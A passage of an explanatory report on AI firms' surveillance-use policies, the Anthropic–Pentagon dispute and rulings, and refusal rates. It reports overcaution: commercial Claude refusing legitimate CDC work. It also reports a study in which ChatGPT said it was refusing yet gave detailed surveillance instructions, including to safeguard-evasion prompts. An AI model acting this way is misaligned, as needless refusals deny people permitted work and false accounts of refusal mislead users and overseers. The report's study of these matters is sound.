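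OpenAI's rules of October 2025 barred face recognition databases built without consent, real-time remote biometric identification in public places for law enforcement, and profiling people by their behaviour or personal traits. They also required human review of high-stakes decisions, including those on migration and law enforcement. Google's rules barred tracking or monitoring people without consent, and automated decisions that seriously harm someone's rights without human supervision. xAI's brief, general rules barred violating people's privacy and making high-stakes automated decisions about their safety or legal rights. The companies revise these documents often, so the wording may have changed during 2026.

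Government customers can get different terms. Anthropic's are the best documented, because a judge described them in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). In January 2026, Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon had fewer restrictions than its commercial policy. It allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it had always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

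OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's broader terms, which allow use for all lawful purposes. In early March 2026 it announced additional wording against deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses personal data bought from companies. Because the wording covers only deliberate surveillance, it could still allow an analyst to collect Americans' data while looking for someone else.

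Less is known about Google and xAI. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department, which now calls itself the Department of War, to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. If officials followed that order, Google and xAI have probably accepted the wording too.

### When the model comes through a contractor

Claude first reached the Pentagon in late 2024 through an arrangement with Palantir, according to The Washington Times (2026). In such an arrangement, the contractor agrees to the developer's usage policy and builds the model into its own product, so the officer who uses the product may never see the policy.

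The developer may also be unable to see what the officer does. Once Anthropic supplies its model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, it can't read the department's prompts, change the model or shut it down. The government version of Claude records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic has no access to the scores, and the monitoring software can't block anything. Anthropic's limits on use are therefore purely contractual. Clearview knows more about how customers use its product, because it can at least count their searches.

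Developers make government versions of their models partly because commercial safeguards can interfere with legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem. A public health agency may have good reason to ask questions about dangerous diseases that a developer would not want its model to answer for everyone.

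### From the 2025 contract to the blacklist

Relations between Anthropic and the Pentagon were good at first. The department gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed the two-year contract. That autumn, the two sides began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two restrictions on surveillance and weapons.

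On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. He said that if it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it working with the government, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

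Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company. The ban also reached DHS, whose leaders told staff to use firewalls to block all the department's users from Anthropic's tools.

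Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice of it on 4 March. That same day, the Pentagon's negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction that suspended the government-wide ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and one of the two designations. The Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* (2026) quotes her as calling it an "Orwellian notion" that the government could brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it.

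The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., was more sympathetic to the government and on 8 April declined to suspend the other designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains vital technology during an active military conflict, according to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

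### The Pentagon's argument and Anthropic's

The Pentagon mainly argues that the government should decide how the military uses AI, because Congress and the courts set limits on the military and voters choose the president who commands it. In its view, a contract that forbids something the law allows gives a private company with unelected executives influence over military operations. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors, and that they would never hold "any veto power" over it.

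Michael made the practical case in a four-page memo and later declarations to the court. He objected that Anthropic's terms "would constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law". He also said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. If they did propose that, the objection is serious, because a commander under attack can't wait for a company to answer the phone. Lin noted, however, that the record contained no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy.

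Michael's other example was a conversation in which an Anthropic executive questioned, to a software vendor, the use of Claude in a military operation. The Pentagon could reasonably want to know whether a supplier might object during a war. But Amodei had confirmed before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use, and Michael did not identify anything the company had done to stop it.

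Michael's memo also warned of a technical risk, that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. By the summer, government lawyers had dropped that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly build its own moral and policy judgments into a future version. *Judge*, an Associated Press report (Huamani, 2026), reports that they told Lin that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department can't evaluate them as it would physical hardware. This is a reasonable worry about language models generally, since tests can't cover every situation. But the government conceded that Claude is no riskier in this respect than other models, so its case against Anthropic rested on a loss of trust.

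Anthropic gave different reasons for its two limits. It said Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes things possible that "existing law was not written to address". It also feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended.

Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He said Anthropic had never objected to particular operations, and he repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

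Anthropic's argument is stronger on weapons than on surveillance. A developer has tested its model and may know better than a general what the model can't do reliably, but it has no similar expertise in how much surveillance a democracy should permit. The Pentagon has a good case that elected officials should settle that question, though the case would be stronger if Congress had recently done so. EFF, which supported Anthropic in court, criticises Congress for the same reason. Its *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) objects to a system in which a few military officials and an AI company decide Americans' exposure to surveillance in closed-door negotiations.

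The Pentagon could have resolved the disagreement by buying a different model. Its lawyers found it much harder to justify the penalties that went beyond switching models.

### What the August ruling decided

On 27 August 2026, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for protected speech, and the Fifth Amendment by denying it notice and a chance to respond.

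To win on retaliation, Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial reason for the government's actions. The Pentagon replied that it would have acted in the same way if Anthropic had refused its terms silently. Lin rejected this for several reasons:

- Anthropic's two restrictions had been in place for two years, while the Pentagon gave it security clearances and praised its work.
- The record contains no mention of a supply chain risk until the dispute became public.
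- Michael's memo says that the risk grew when Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" through the press.
- The government said in another filing that it feared secret changes to Claude whatever the contract said. Accepting the Pentagon's terms would therefore not have saved Anthropic.

Michael's "very close" email also counted against the government, because it is hard to believe he considered Anthropic an unacceptable threat while trying to finish a contract with it.

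Lin found that the designation also violated the statute it was based on. Congress passed that law to protect sensitive military systems from an "adversary" who might sabotage them. The law requires the Pentagon to consider less intrusive measures, and the record does not show that the Pentagon considered any. The department's own rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote it instead. The law also gave Hegseth no power to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

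The government had already retreated from that last claim. Its lawyers said the designation did not stop military contractors from using Claude for other customers, or from using it, under a general licence, to write software for a Pentagon security system, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

Under the ruling, the government can still refuse to buy on a developer's terms. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is "undisputedly free" to choose its AI vendor, and her order lets agencies lawfully end their contracts with Anthropic. DHS acted unlawfully when it cut the company off to comply with the president's order, but it could still choose another model for ordinary reasons.

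EFF points out that Lin also did not decide whether a company's choices about how customers may use its technology are protected speech. The ruling therefore protects Anthropic's right to criticise the Pentagon more clearly than its right to restrict what the Pentagon does with Claude.

The case also didn't test what happens when an agency accepts a limit and then breaks it. Anthropic could presumably end the contract or sue for breach, like any other supplier. But it would first have to learn of the breach, and a court might be reluctant to order the military to stop using a tool during a conflict.

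### The D.C. Circuit's opposite result

Anthropic lost its other case on 25 September. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a 2–1 majority upheld the exclusion of Claude from the department's supply chain. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The majority found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude in its systems presented a national security risk covered by the law, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority left it to the secretary to weigh the risks of a new technology, and also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims.

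The two courts applied different statutes, which partly explains the opposite results. Lin's case concerned a law about sabotage by an "adversary". The appeals court applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may interfere with a product. An American company that disagrees with the Pentagon fits the second definition much more easily. But the difference in statutes does not explain why the courts disagreed over the Constitution, since both cases arose from the same events.

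On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports the company's argument that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress's own words better describe the threats it had in mind.

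The court had not announced a decision on the request by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to it, because it has reversed panel rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a prediction, but they show that the full court is willing to overrule its panels.

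For now, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work on them, but Lin's ruling blocks the wider ban unless a higher court reverses it. A developer that insists on a limit therefore risks losing more than a single contract. Smaller companies that depend on military work may decide that the limit isn't worth the risk.

### The contracts and "minimal refusal rates"

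Besides writing a usage policy, a developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, which works even if nobody monitors the customer. Documents that The Intercept obtained through a public records lawsuit suggest the Pentagon wanted as few refusals as possible.

The documents run to more than 400 pages and cover the July 2025 contracts with all four developers and later amendments. The contracts' stated purpose is to build prototypes that "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026). The planned uses range from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". That purpose is broad enough to cover identity checks, although Biddle does not report any contract that mentions them. Many pages are heavily redacted. One document covers OpenAI's work on classified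 networks, but in September the government had not yet released the equivalent documents for the other three companies.

An amended OpenAI contract calls for a version of the company's technology with "minimal refusal rates", but whether OpenAI agreed to this is disputed. According to *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026), the company's spokesperson says that the clause comes from an earlier draft, that OpenAI rejected it, and that the signed contract does not contain it. The Pentagon also says the document was a draft.

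The evidence is mixed on whether the document is the signed contract. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the released documents is marked as a draft. On 6 February, both sides signed a paper indicating that OpenAI had agreed to an amendment with the same version number. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then told The Intercept hours later to disregard that. An unredacted copy of the signed amendment would settle the question. Either way, the clause is good evidence of what the Pentagon asked for.

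It can be reasonable to want a low refusal rate. The CDC's trouble with Claude shows that a model can refuse legitimate work, and a soldier translating a threat needs the translation. But when a model rarely refuses, the contract is the main limit on how an agency uses it. If the contract permits every lawful use, the developer's own limits have little effect.

### How often ChatGPT helped with surveillance

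Refusals may be a weak safeguard even in products for the public. In October 2026, *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain 2026) reported on 110 surveillance-related requests made to ChatGPT's public website between March and May. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 plain requests (60 per cent) and 40 of the 55 that used techniques for getting around a model's safeguards (73 per cent). It rarely mentioned OpenAI's policies or suggested an approach that would better protect privacy. Sometimes it said it was refusing but gave detailed instructions anyway.

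These percentages apply only to this set of requests, which Hussain chose to show the range of help ChatGPT might give. Some of the requests could come from an engineer doing ordinary work, such as setting up face recognition with several cameras. The two halves also covered different tasks, so the gap between 60 and 73 per cent does not measure how well the evasion techniques work. The study did not test the versions that governments use, or any model from Anthropic, Google or xAI. It does show that a ban in a usage policy doesn't mean the model will refuse.

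### Three uses under each policy

Suppose that a soldier, an immigration officer and an analyst each use a language model for a different task:

- The soldier photographs one man's identity card. The model reads the name and compares the printed photo with the man's face, which is verification.
- The officer gives the model old records on 200 people with deportation orders, and asks which address is most likely for each.
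- The analyst has bought phone locations and shopping records on 5,000 people, and asks the model to link them to names, homes and regular contacts.

The table applies each rule as if it governed all three customers. The public policies are the 2025 versions, except Google's, which dates from December 2024.

| Rule | Soldier, one card | Officer, 200 addresses | Analyst, 5,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
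| Pentagon's "all lawful uses" | Allowed if lawful | Allowed if lawful | Allowed if lawful |
| Anthropic's Pentagon terms | Allowed | Probably allowed | Barred if they are Americans |
| OpenAI's added Pentagon wording | Allowed | Barred if it deliberately tracks Americans | Barred if it deliberately tracks Americans |
| Anthropic's public policy | Reading allowed; face comparison doubtful | Barred as tracking without consent | Barred as tracking without consent |
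| OpenAI's public policy | Allowed if a person reviews the decision | Probably allowed with human review | Probably barred as profiling |
| Google's public policy | Allowed with human supervision | Probably barred as tracking without consent | Probably barred as tracking without consent |
| xAI's public policy | Allowed if a person decides | Allowed if a person decides | Unclear |

A ban on "mass surveillance" clearly doesn't cover the soldier's check of one man. It probably doesn't cover the officer's search either, because the list names specific people whom ICE has a legal reason to find. That could change if the officer asked for every address in a city where someone with an "immigration nexus" might live, since that list would be much longer and would include naturalised citizens. The known terms don't specify how many people make surveillance "mass", so the developer and the agency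 could disagree in good faith about this second request.

The words "of Americans" matter at least as much, because most of the people ICE looks for are not citizens, and a ban that protects only Americans might not cover them. Anthropic's emails also use the term "U.S. persons", which in American intelligence law includes green-card holders. Even that reading would leave out people with expired visas and most asylum seekers, although any large search for them would also include their American relatives and flatmates.

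The Pentagon's "all lawful uses" standard and a ban on mass surveillance differ most in how they treat the analyst's task. American agencies often buy data that they would need a warrant to demand from a phone company. They have argued that the Supreme Court's *Carpenter* decision on phone location records does not apply to data that anyone can buy. If they are right, the Pentagon's standard permits the analyst's work, while Anthropic's terms forbid it when the data is about Americans.

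Language models make this old practice much more powerful. If an analyst needed half an hour to piece together one person's records, doing so for 5,000 people would take 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work. A model could do it far faster, so an agency would no longer have to choose whom to investigate. Patel (2026) warns in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* that the Pentagon could use models this way on Americans.

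The Pentagon can reply that a warrant rule for purchased data should come from Congress. A law would be a better solution than a contract, because an analyst who can't use Claude could run the same data through another model. But until Congress passes one, a contract may be the only thing that forbids the analysis.

That contract would need more precise wording than "mass surveillance of Americans". It could require the agency to get a warrant or outside approval above a set number of people, specify whether purchased data counts, and define whom it protects. It could also let an independent auditor read the prompts, since Anthropic can't see them and the Pentagon may have good reasons to keep them secret.

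None of this would help the man with the identity card if the model misread his birth date or wrongly matched his face. The clause that would help him requires a person to review the decision. The experiments on face matching suggest that the reviewer should also have his fingerprints or another document to check.
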